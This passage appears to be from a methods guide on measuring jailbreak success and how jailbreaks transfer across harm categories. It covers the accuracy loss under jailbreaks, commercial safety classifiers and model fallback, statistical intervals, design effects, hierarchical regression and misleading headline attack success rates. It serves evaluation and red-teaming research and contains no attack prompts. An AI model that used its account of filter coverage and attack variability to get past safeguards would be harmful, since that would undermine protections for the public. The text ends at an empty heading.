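The baseline is the same model's accuracy before anyone makes it refuse. In one experiment, a system prompt made Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and jailbreaks then got it to answer. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. If the jailbreak also succeeds on only half the questions, an attacker gets a correct answer 30% of the time.

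Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning. These figures probably understate the loss a typical attacker would see, because they tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result.

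These figures reflect refusals and failures to decode as well as answer quality, because Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions. *The Jailbreak Tax*, by contrast, counts only successful jailbreaks. Guessing also limits the measured loss. With four options per question, a model that scored 80% on plainly worded questions and guessed at random under a jailbreak would still score about 25%, a relative loss of 69% rather than 100%.

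The loss also varied with the type of question. Averaged over the models, it was 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall and 21.8% on the one that required the most reasoning. The weakest model lost 26% to 35% on every test, which is consistent with being unable to read the prompts at all. The stronger models tended to lose more on tests that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, because there were only five tests and they differed in other ways. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

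A technique might therefore transfer well from fraud to simple factual questions about weapons but poorly to long technical projects. An evaluator could check this by measuring how much the technique lowers the model's performance on harmless tasks that resemble each harm, such as writing an honest sales letter in place of a fraudulent one and planning a routine laboratory procedure in place of biological weapons work.

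Jailbreaks making a model's answers worse is a reasonable explanation for older or smaller models, but a weaker one for frontier models. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume jailbreaks will make a frontier model much less capable when they argue that it is safe. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and its successors probably lose even less capability when jailbroken.

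### Filters for particular domains

In commercial systems, the difference often comes from safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier flagged a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. An outside partner tested Fable 5 on single-turn harmful cyber requests and found that it complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

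That is an impressive result for cybersecurity, but weak evidence about self-harm or hate, which these classifiers don't cover. Protection can differ even between closely related harms. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers should block phishing that delivers malware, but that fraud and scams without a cyber element are outside their scope. Separate classifiers may cover some of these. A benchmark category that combines hacking with fraud would therefore average over two levels of protection. Anthropic's draft severity scale also defines a jailbreak's breadth by how many offensive cyber tasks it works on, so a technique could get the top score for breadth without working on any other kind of harm.

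A filter can also target a particular technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. A success rate measured before that change would now be badly out of date.

To find out how much filters contribute, an evaluator has to record which layer stopped each request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this for several commercial models, using the status codes providers return. The table shows some results for Claude Opus 5 on plain prompts.

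| Test set | Type of prompt | Stopped by filter | Refused by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless but may look unsafe | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless but may look unsafe | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 16.3% | 80.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 34.6% | 59.7% |

The system stopped nearly all the harmful prompts in both StrongREJECT and HarmBench, but the filter accounted for about 17% of the total in the first and 37% in the second. That difference probably reflects the subjects of the prompts. The providers differed even more. Across all 7,664 prompts in the study, filters stopped 794 for Opus 5, 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Haiku 4.5.

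Without the filter, Opus 5 might have refused anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. It refused 6.2% with the filter in place, but the filter had already removed another 17.4%, and the model might have refused all or none of those.

Filters probably don't explain the differences between harms in the MLCommons results, because all eight models are open-weight and anyone can run them without the developer's filters.

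### The model alone and the whole system

For a filter that acts before the model answers, the two success rates have a simple relationship:

Success rate of the whole system = share of prompts that pass the filter × success rate on those prompts

A technique might succeed on half of fraud requests and half of biology requests when no filter is present. If a filter then stops 95% of the biology requests at random, the success rates for the whole system will be 50% for fraud and 2.5% for biology. The technique would seem to transfer perfectly between these harms if tested on the model alone, but hardly at all if tested on the whole system.

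Filters can also hide a difference between categories. If the technique succeeds on 60% of cyber requests and 5% of hate requests on the model alone, a filter that stops 11 of every 12 cyber requests lowers the cyber rate to 5% as well. An evaluator who tested only the product might conclude that the model's training protected it equally well against both.

The rate for the whole system is the right one for a buyer who wants to know what users can get out of a product today. It can change even if the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a narrower biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a harmless biology question that failed in July might have succeeded after the update. The new classifier still generally stopped harmful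 requests in Anthropic's tests.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Results from claude.ai may therefore not apply to customers who use the same model with their own instructions.

The rate for the model alone is more useful for learning whether safety training generalizes from one harm to another, and for estimating the risk if a filter is removed. Developers sometimes remove filters deliberately. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

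Success rates can also differ between categories because some systems switch models. For example, Fable 5 might answer the self-harm prompts while Opus 4.8 answers the flagged biology prompts. Anthropic tells users when a switch occurs, so an evaluator can report those responses separately. For its own cyber tests, Anthropic used a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus.

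Comparing versions of the same model with different safeguards is a good way to isolate the effect of a filter. At the June launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 with both cyber and biology safeguards, Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and a planned version for biologists with only the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted. An authorized tester could send all three the same prompts about cyberattacks, biology and fraud, in both plain and transformed form. If a technique failed on cyber requests in Fable but worked as well on them as on fraud requests once the cyber safeguards were lifted, the filter would explain the difference. If it still failed, the tester could use harmless cyber requests to check whether the model understood the transformed prompts. If it did, the tester would have good reason to attribute the failure to the model's training.

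## Estimating transfer and its uncertainty

An evaluator can choose good prompts, check the judge and account for filters, and still have too few results to compare two harms. If a jailbreak fails in all ten attempts on weapons prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval. A one-sided calculation, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, gives a limit of 26%.

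### Intervals for small samples

Most published error bars come from a formula that works well only in large samples:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of independent prompts. The formula relies on the fact that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The table compares the formula with two 95% intervals designed for counts of successes and failures.

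| Successes | Standard formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 24 | −4% to 12% | 1% to 20% | 0.1% to 21% |
| 5 of 24 | 5% to 37% | 9% to 40% | 7% to 42% |

The standard formula for a confidence interval does worst when successes are rare, as they usually are for the harms that developers guard against most carefully. It implies that a technique certainly never works if all ten attempts fail, and it gives a range that includes negative success rates if one of 24 attempts succeeds.

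Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer et al. recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every possible rate as equally likely. The exact interval is safe but wider than it needs to be. Their main simulations favored the Bayesian interval because they drew the true rates from the distribution it assumes, but it generally did no worse than the standard interval when they used other distributions.

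To estimate a success rate of about 20% to within five points, an evaluator needs about 246 independent prompts (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05²). A ten-point margin requires 62. For eleven categories, the five-point margin requires about 2,700 prompts in total, ten times as many as MLCommons used. The difference between two categories would still have a margin of about seven points, because it combines the errors in both rates.

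### Many responses to a few prompts

Sending 24 prompts to a model ten times each provides less information than sending 240 different prompts once each. If the model always refuses a request, the evaluator learns nothing new from the tenth refusal.

*New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same 24 weapons prompts can give a very precise estimate of a jailbreak's success rate on those 24. But a claim of transfer is about weapons requests in general, so the evaluator has to treat the prompts as a sample of those requests.

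The psychologist Herbert Clark made the same argument about language experiments in 1973. Researchers tested people on a short list of words and checked statistically whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. Some of their findings could therefore have been true only of the words they tested.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that arises when a model answers the same question differently each time from the noise that comes from sampling questions. More responses per prompt reduce only the first kind. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect:

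- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
- Effective number of observations = total responses ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of responses to each prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. When ρ is 0, responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and when it is 1, responses to the same prompt always agree.

If Maple and colleagues tried every technique on every prompt and model, each of the 24 prompts in an MLCommons category has 88 responses under attack, for a total of 2,112 per category. The table shows how much information those responses contain at different values of ρ.

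| ρ | Design effect | 2,112 responses count as | Margin of error around 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,112 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.04 | 4.5 | 471 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.2 | 18.4 | 115 | ±7.3 points |
| 0.74 | 65.4 | 32 | ±13.8 points |
| 1 | 88 | 24 | ±16.0 points |

Maple and colleagues don't publish ρ, so the 0.2 is an assumption. The values 0.04 and 0.74 come from other kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same math question with the details changed, and about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. Responses to one harmful request from eight models under eleven techniques are presumably less alike than one model's answers to near-identical math questions, but more alike than its answers to different coding tasks.

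Qiu also tested how well the design effect predicts real errors. A model's score typically varied by 2.65 points between draws of 100 math problems from 100 different templates, and by 9.24 points between draws of ten problems from each of ten templates. The simple formula, using a ρ estimated from separate questions, understated such increases by 13% to 21%, mainly because it did not account for the small pool from which Qiu drew the templates. A fuller formula that did was accurate to within a few percent. The simple formula is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide for planning a jailbreak test.

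If the correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.2, 24 prompts can never provide more information than 120 independent responses (24 ÷ 0.2), however many times each prompt is repeated. An evaluator who needs the equivalent of 246 independent responses could use 89 prompts with five responses each, or 246 prompts with one each. The second plan needs about 200 fewer responses, although a few repeats are useful for estimating ρ.

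The correlation between responses to the same prompt can also differ between categories with the same average. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, two sets of reasoning questions both averaged about 83%. In one set, models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In the other, more of the variation was between attempts at the same question. If weapons prompts resembled the first set and fraud prompts the second, the same number of responses would give a less precise estimate for weapons.

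Prompts can also overlap. Ten weapons prompts might express only three ideas in different words, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find such groups. Accounting for these groups reduced the average error of their estimates by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to attack.

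### One regression for every category

A hierarchical regression estimates both the effect in each category and how much the effects vary. Analyzing each category separately would ignore what the fraud results might reveal about weapons, while combining all the responses would hide any difference between the two. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such regressions, even to tests with fewer than 20 results. Its examples concern models' abilities, but jailbreak results are similarly nested, with responses grouped by prompt and prompts by category.

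The simplest version covers one technique, one category and one target model. It uses the logarithm of the odds, which unlike a percentage has no upper or lower limit:

log odds of an unsafe response = α + βx

x is 0 for plain prompts and 1 for transformed prompts, so α (alpha) is the log odds at baseline and β (beta) is the amount the technique adds, which is the log of the odds ratio. If a technique raises the unsafe rate from 10% to 25%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3 and β is about 1.1.

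To cover several harms, the evaluator gives each category c its own baseline α(c) and its own effect β(c). Some prompts are also easier to jailbreak than others in the same category, and some models are less safe than others. The regression therefore needs terms for each prompt i and each model j:

log odds = α(c) + u(i) + v(j) + [β(c) + w(i) + z(j)] × x

The terms u(i) and v(j) allow the baseline unsafe rate to vary by prompt and model, and w(i) and z(j) allow the technique's effect to vary by prompt and model. Without w(i), the regression would treat 88 responses to one unusually vulnerable weapons prompt as strong evidence about weapons in general.

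The last step links the categories:

β(c) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The evaluator assumes that the category effects, measured as log odds ratios, follow a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation τ (tau), and estimates both from the data. μ is the technique's average effect across categories, and τ measures how much the effect varies between them, so a larger τ means less consistent transfer. If τ is 0, the odds ratio is the same for every category. If τ is 0.2, about 95% of categories have odds ratios within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one. If τ is 0.8, that factor is almost 5, so a technique with a typical odds ratio of 3 might have an odds ratio of 0.6 in some categories and 14 in others.

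Reporting only μ would hide this. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter's *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* compares eight real clinical trials with consistent results to 80 invented trials with widely varying results. The average effect was the same in both sets, and so was its margin of error, because the larger number of invented trials compensated for their variation. But a doctor could expect similar results everywhere only from the first treatment.

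### Partial pooling

The regression also improves the estimate for each category by moving it toward the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple case, with s as the standard error of the category's own estimate,

Pooled estimate = (1 − λ) × category's own estimate + λ × average, where λ = s² ÷ (s² + τ²)

The category's own estimate moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way to the average. λ is close to 0 when that estimate is precise and close to 1 when it rests on very few successes. λ also depends on τ, since the average is a better guide when the technique has similar effects on every harm.

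Partial pooling also stops the category with the most prompts from dominating the overall result. Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most were reasoning questions. The regression's overall estimate was midway between the coding and reasoning estimates. In a follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could make two models seem different when they weren't.

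Bayesian regressions require a prior for τ, an assumption about its likely values made before seeing the data, and the choice of prior can determine the result. For the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that put 95% of the probability on a spread between domains of less than 0.2. They had thousands of questions, easily enough data to outweigh the prior, but with 24 prompts per category the same prior would pull the category effects together and make almost any technique seem to transfer well. An evaluator measuring transfer needs a much wider prior, such as one that puts 95% of the probability below 2, and should show how the results change under other priors.

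Pooling can also mislead if one category differs for a known reason. If a developer has built a filter only for weapons, an average dominated by unfiltered harms will pull the weapons estimate in the wrong direction. Higgins and colleagues suggest treating effects as similar only after allowing for such differences. The evaluator can add a term for whether a category has a dedicated filter, so that τ describes only the variation that filters don't explain. This works only if several categories have filters and several don't.

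### Forecasting the effect on an untested harm

The average effect doesn't show what a technique will do to a harm nobody has tested. That takes a prediction interval, for which Higgins and colleagues proposed a simple formula:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ and τ are the estimates, and SE is the standard error of μ. The multiplier t depends on the number of categories, and is 2.26 for eleven. Testing more categories shrinks SE but not τ, so if a technique's effects really vary across categories, the forecast stays wide however much data the evaluator collects.

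Mátrai and colleagues give a medical example in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. In seven trials, an antidepressant lowered scores on a depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo did, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97 points. The average benefit is clear, but the prediction intervals from most methods included zero, and the widest ran from an 8.1-point improvement to a slight worsening.

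The MLCommons results allow a similar calculation, though only a crude one. The eleven odds ratios run from 0.8 for sexual content to 12.6 for violent crimes. Their logarithms have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.79. Treating them as an ordinary sample of eleven, with a multiplier of 2.23, gives these results:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds ratio across categories | 2.3 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
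| Odds ratio in a new category | 2.3 | 0.4 to 14 |

The attacks clearly raised the unsafe rate on average, but their effect on a new category could range from cutting the odds of an unsafe response by more than half to multiplying them by 14. If models answered 5% of plain requests in that category, the rate under attack could be from about 2% to 43%. There is about a one in six chance that the attacks would lower the rate.

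The spread for a single technique on a single model could well be larger, since these figures pool eleven techniques and eight models.

The calculation also gives every category the same weight, even though the estimate for violent crimes depends on just three unsafe responses at baseline. If all the responses were independent, weighting the categories by precision would lower the average odds ratio from 2.3 to 2.1. Partial pooling would reduce the odds ratio for violent crimes from 12.6 to about 6, while the odds ratio for sexual content would rise only from 0.84 to 0.90.

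Some of the spread of 0.79 is sampling noise, since the measured effects would differ even if the true effects were identical. If responses are independent, subtracting the expected noise leaves a τ of about 0.73 and a prediction interval of 0.4 to 12. If ρ is 0.2, the noise is larger, and subtracting it leaves a τ of about 0.6 and an interval of roughly 0.55 to 9. The second calculation probably subtracts too much noise, because the plain and transformed prompts share base requests and some of the noise cancels. The judge's errors add further uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for it that can be used if the judge's error rates are known for each category.

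Eleven categories are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Ignoring the other problems, a standard deviation of 0.79 from eleven values is compatible with a true value between about 0.55 and 1.4. When Mátrai and colleagues simulated cases like the antidepressant example, with seven trials, most methods produced 95% intervals that covered only 80% to 90% of true effects on average. Coverage varied widely between individual intervals, and many covered more than 99%. The parametric bootstrap, a more elaborate method, came close to 95% on average, but its coverage also varied widely between intervals.

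The formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out. A jailbreak's effects might instead form two groups, large on most harms and almost zero on those with a dedicated filter. Mátrai and colleagues found that average coverage was much the same when true effects fell into two groups. A single wide interval would still describe a technique with two such groups poorly, so the evaluator should report them separately.

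Finally, evaluators did not choose the eleven categories at random, so the forecast applies only to harms that seem likely to respond like them. Those could include a new category such as harassment, but probably not a harm that evaluators left out because it was unusually dangerous or illegal to test.

### Leaving out one category at a time

An evaluator can check such forecasts without testing any new harms. The evaluator removes one category, fits the regression to the rest, predicts the effect in the missing category and compares the prediction with the actual result, then repeats this for every category. Removing random prompts instead would be a much easier test, because the regression would already have been fitted to other prompts about the same harm.

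The table applies the crude calculation to five of the MLCommons categories, each time using only the other ten.

| Category left out | Predicted odds ratio | 95% prediction interval | Actual odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.9 | 0.5 to 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2.1 | 0.3 to 13 | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2.2 | 0.3 to 15 | 3.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2.4 | 0.4 to 16 | 1.2 |
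| Sexual content | 2.5 | 0.4 to 15 | 0.8 |

Ten of the eleven actual values fall inside their intervals. The exception, violent crimes, may not be a real miss, because the interval is for the true effect and 12.6 is a noisy estimate of that effect. Even if all the responses were independent, allowing for this noise would raise the upper limit to about 12.7, just enough to include 12.6.

The intervals pass this test mainly because they are very wide, so an evaluator should report their width along with the number of misses. It also helps to compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that every category has the average odds ratio, to see whether the regression's extra detail brings its predictions closer to the actual results.

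The held-out category must not overlap with the others. Qiu first divided a set of math templates at random within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the test set at another level. Repeating the analysis with separate questions barely changed the main results, but it showed that one type of interval was less reliable than it had seemed. Harm categories can overlap in the same way. A request about grooming might have near-copies under both child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes, and leaving out only one of those categories would make prediction look easier than it is. The evaluator should remove such copies and avoid using the held-out category to choose the technique's settings, though measuring the category's baseline is fine.

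### Showing that effects are similar

An interaction test checks whether a technique's effect depends on the harm. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the effects are equal, particularly if the test is small.

Suppose a technique turns 10 of 24 fraud responses from safe to unsafe, and 5 of 24 weapons responses, with no changes in the other direction. The Resilience Gap is 42 points for fraud and 21 for weapons. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.12), but its 95% interval runs from −5 to 44 points, so the technique could work slightly better on weapons or far better on fraud.

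Clustering makes this mistake more likely to go unnoticed, because the same data can give opposite results depending on how correlated the responses are assumed to be. If all the MLCommons responses were independent, differences as large as those between the eleven odds ratios would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. With a ρ of 0.2, and without allowing for the prompts shared between conditions, they would arise about 8% of the time. An evaluator might report overwhelming evidence of a difference in the first case and no significant difference in the second, but neither result would show how large the differences are. Higgins and colleagues advise against relying on such tests, partly because the tests often miss real differences, and recommend estimating the spread instead.

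An equivalence test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, so an evaluator can run it by checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the fraud and weapons example, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 40 points, so the test fails with a margin of ten points. The evaluator should report that they have shown neither a difference nor a similarity.

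Luettgau and colleagues instead propose treating two results as equivalent if one 95% interval lies completely inside the other, as different if the intervals don't overlap, and as inconclusive otherwise. This rule has a serious flaw, because a lack of data can make two results seem equivalent. Suppose a large test puts the success rate for fraud between 18% and 22%, while 24 weapons prompts put the rate for weapons between 9% and 40%. The fraud interval lies inside the weapons interval, so the two would count as equivalent, even though the technique might work twice as well on weapons. More weapons prompts would narrow the weapons interval and might change the verdict. A fixed margin avoids this problem because a wide interval can never pass.

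Equivalence tests need large samples. Suppose that in each of two categories, a technique changes a fifth of responses from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe. An evaluator would need about 275 independent prompts per category to have an 80% chance of showing that the increases in the unsafe response rate are within ten percentage points of each other. Eleven categories form 55 pairs, and all of them would have to pass the test to support a claim that the technique works about equally well across the categories.

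When there are many categories, it is more practical to set a limit on τ. An evaluator might decide in advance that a technique transfers well if the whole 95% interval for τ is below 0.2. How low the estimate must be to meet this limit depends heavily on the number of categories. With eleven, the upper end of the interval is at least 1.75 times the estimate, however many prompts each category contains, so the estimate would have to be below about 0.11. With 44 categories the factor falls to 1.27, and an estimate of 0.15 would be low enough if sampling noise were negligible.

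## How headline success rates mislead

A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a technique works on every kind of harm. It can also come from a favorable mix of prompts, a large number of attempts, or selective reporting. Readers can easily miss this because they usually see one overall rate, not a separate result for each harm category.

### The mix of harms

An overall rate is a weighted average:

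Overall ASR = sum of (category's share of the prompts × category's ASR)

The invented technique A, for example, scored 49% when four-fifths of the prompts were about fraud and 16% when four-fifths were about weapons. Different mixes can also make a better technique look worse. Suppose technique C succeeds on 65% of fraud prompts and 10% of weapons prompts, beating A by five points on each. If one team tests A on the mostly-fraud mix and another tests C on the mostly-weapons mix, A will score 49% and C will score 21%.

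Giving every category equal weight prevents this, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether they weight requests or categories equally. But an equally weighted average still depends on which categories are included. In the MLCommons results, attacks raised the unsafe rate by 7.57 points across eleven equally sized categories. In the same data, the rise would have been 14.7 points if the benchmark had covered only violent crimes and weapons, and 0.7 points if it had covered only sexual content, privacy and self-harm.

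An overall rate does put some limits on the rate in each category. If the overall ASR is A and a category makes up a share w of the prompts, then

Lowest possible ASR in the category = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ w

or zero if that is negative. If a tenth of the prompts are about weapons, an overall ASR of 95% means that the technique succeeded on at least half of them. An overall ASR of 90% is compatible with complete failure on weapons.

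Averages over techniques can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues' eight techniques had a mean success rate of 68.3% when scored by refusal matching, but including the plain prompts as a ninth row lowers the mean to 62.1%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know whether the plain prompts were included.

### Many attempts per request

Suppose a request counts as a success if any attempt on it works, and each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working on a weapons request and a 5% chance on a fraud request.

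| Attempts per request | Weapons | Fraud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 46 points |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 54 points |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 36 points |
| 500 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

An evaluator who treats rates within ten points as similar would conclude that the technique transfers well after one attempt, badly after 40, and almost perfectly after 500, even though the model's behavior is the same throughout. An attacker would need an average of 100 attempts to succeed on a weapons request and 20 on a fraud request, but this fivefold difference isn't visible in the last row.

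A large number of attempts can also hide that a technique adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 83% of plain prompts succeeded on Llama 2 within 50 attempts. Most of the jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tried on that model scored below 60%, with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so this doesn't prove that the jailbreaks were useless, but it shows why a fair comparison gives plain prompts as many attempts as the technique.

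The effect of extra attempts depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 under 49 combinations of sampling settings. With one response per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all combinations. With 49 responses per prompt, the rate rose as the output became more random, because the randomness gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none.

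Harm categories could differ in the same way. Suppose every fraud request has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, while 5% of weapons requests always succeed and the rest never do. With one attempt per request, both categories have an ASR of 5%. With 100 attempts, the ASR is 99% for fraud and still 5% for weapons. More attempts can therefore create a difference in ASR between categories as well as hide one.

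Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two techniques. Nguyen and colleagues tested two techniques on Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in fiction. When they allowed rewriting up to 25 responses and fiction only one, rewriting had a success rate 32 percentage points higher. When they allowed each up to five responses, fiction's success rate was 50 points higher. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one for the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

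*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave every technique the same number of calls to the target model and found a cleaner reversal. On Llama 3.1 8B, a technique that searches for better prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, against 43.5% for one that tries random variants. After 100 calls, the random technique was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. The same crossover could happen between two harms under one technique if the model is very vulnerable to a few requests for one harm and slightly vulnerable to many requests for the other.

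He and colleagues propose reporting the success rate at every call budget, along with the average number of calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, two techniques tied at 96.0% after 100 calls, but one used 17.9 calls on average and the other 27.4. An evaluator could report both measures for each harm category using data the test already produces.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every response is safe. If the judge flags 1% of safe responses about fraud and 0.1% of those about weapons, the reported success rates will be about 40% and 5%, although such error rates hardly matter for single responses. The problem is worse if the technique uses the judge's scores to guide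 its search, because it may find responses that the judge flags but that wouldn't help an attacker.

A stricter scoring rule lowers success rates and can exaggerate differences between harms. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked a judge for ten verdicts and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's output, so it came from inconsistent judging. Their prompt sets were very small, and a single prompt could sometimes change the rate by ten points, but requiring unanimity has the same effect in a test of any size. If a response has a 95% chance of a harmful verdict for fraud and an 80% chance for weapons, the chance of ten in a row is 60% for fraud and 11% for weapons.

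### Choosing which results to publish

Reporting only a technique's best setting can exaggerate how well it usually works. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal cite a code-based technique whose success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when the programming language changed.

Reporting only the best results from many techniques can make a technique look equally effective across kinds of harm when it isn't. Suppose a researcher tests 20 techniques, each on ten fraud prompts and ten weapons prompts, which is about the scale of SORRY-Bench. Every technique truly succeeds on 60% of fraud requests and only 30% of weapons requests. Each has about a 12% chance of scoring at least as well on weapons as on fraud by luck. If the results are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A paper on that technique alone would appear to give strong evidence of transfer, even if it reported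 the technique's results accurately.

Choosing which category to report can also mislead. If a technique's true success rate is 20% in each of eleven categories, and an evaluator tests 24 independent prompts in each, the highest observed rate will average about 34% and the lowest about 8%. A headline about the "most vulnerable" or "safest" harm would then describe only sampling noise.

Significance tests don't prevent this if there are many of them. With eleven categories in which a technique has no effect, and an independent test at the 5% level in each, the chance of at least one false finding is

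1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

Testing eight models separately on eleven categories takes 88 tests. At a 5% significance threshold, more than four false findings are expected, and there is a 99% chance of at least one. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for one model tested on eleven categories, each category needs a p-value below about 0.45%.

An evaluator who claims that a technique works on at least one of the eleven harms should apply that correction, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The ordinary 5% level is strict enough for the claim that the technique works on all eleven, because that claim requires a significant result in every category, which luck alone will almost never produce.

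For the second claim, the more likely mistake is a false exception. With tests of the usual size, at least one of eleven real effects will probably fall short of statistical significance. The evaluator may then report that the technique works on everything except, for example, self-harm, when the self-harm test was inconclusive.

The best protection is to choose the technique, settings, categories and main comparison in advance, then report everything.

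### What "universal" can mean

Researchers may call a jailbreak universal because it works on every request, in every harm category or on every model. Suppose an evaluator sends eight models 24 transformed prompts in each of eleven categories and collects one response per prompt from each model, or 2,112 in total. The table gives the smallest number of successes that would make each claim literally true.

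| Claim | Successes needed | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Works in every category and on every model | 11 | 0.5% |
| Works in every category on every model | 88 | 4.2% |
| Works on every request, on at least one model | 264 | 12.5% |
| Works on every request on every model | 2,112 | 100% |

A headline can say that a technique works "across eleven harms and eight models" on the basis of only eleven successes, if they cover all eleven categories and happen to include all eight models. Showing that the technique works at least once for every category on every model takes 88 successes. A technique that fails more than 99% of the time could therefore earn the headline, which tells readers little without a minimum success rate for each category on each model.

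A 100% success rate can also depend on combining several versions of a technique. On Mistral 7B, 36 encoding settings together succeeded on every request, but the best single setting succeeded on 81%. An evaluator studying transfer under a fixed transformation would have to report the 81%.

A fixed technique that succeeds on every tested request may still fail on others. If it succeeds on all 24 independent weapons prompts in a test, its true success rate on such prompts could still be 88%.

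A technique can also work in every category but work better in some than in others. In 2025, researchers applied the same stylistic rewriting to 1,200 MLCommons prompts and pooled the results from 25 models. The rate of unsafe responses rose in all twelve harm categories, by between 25 percentage points for sexual content and 45 for privacy.

### From test to headline

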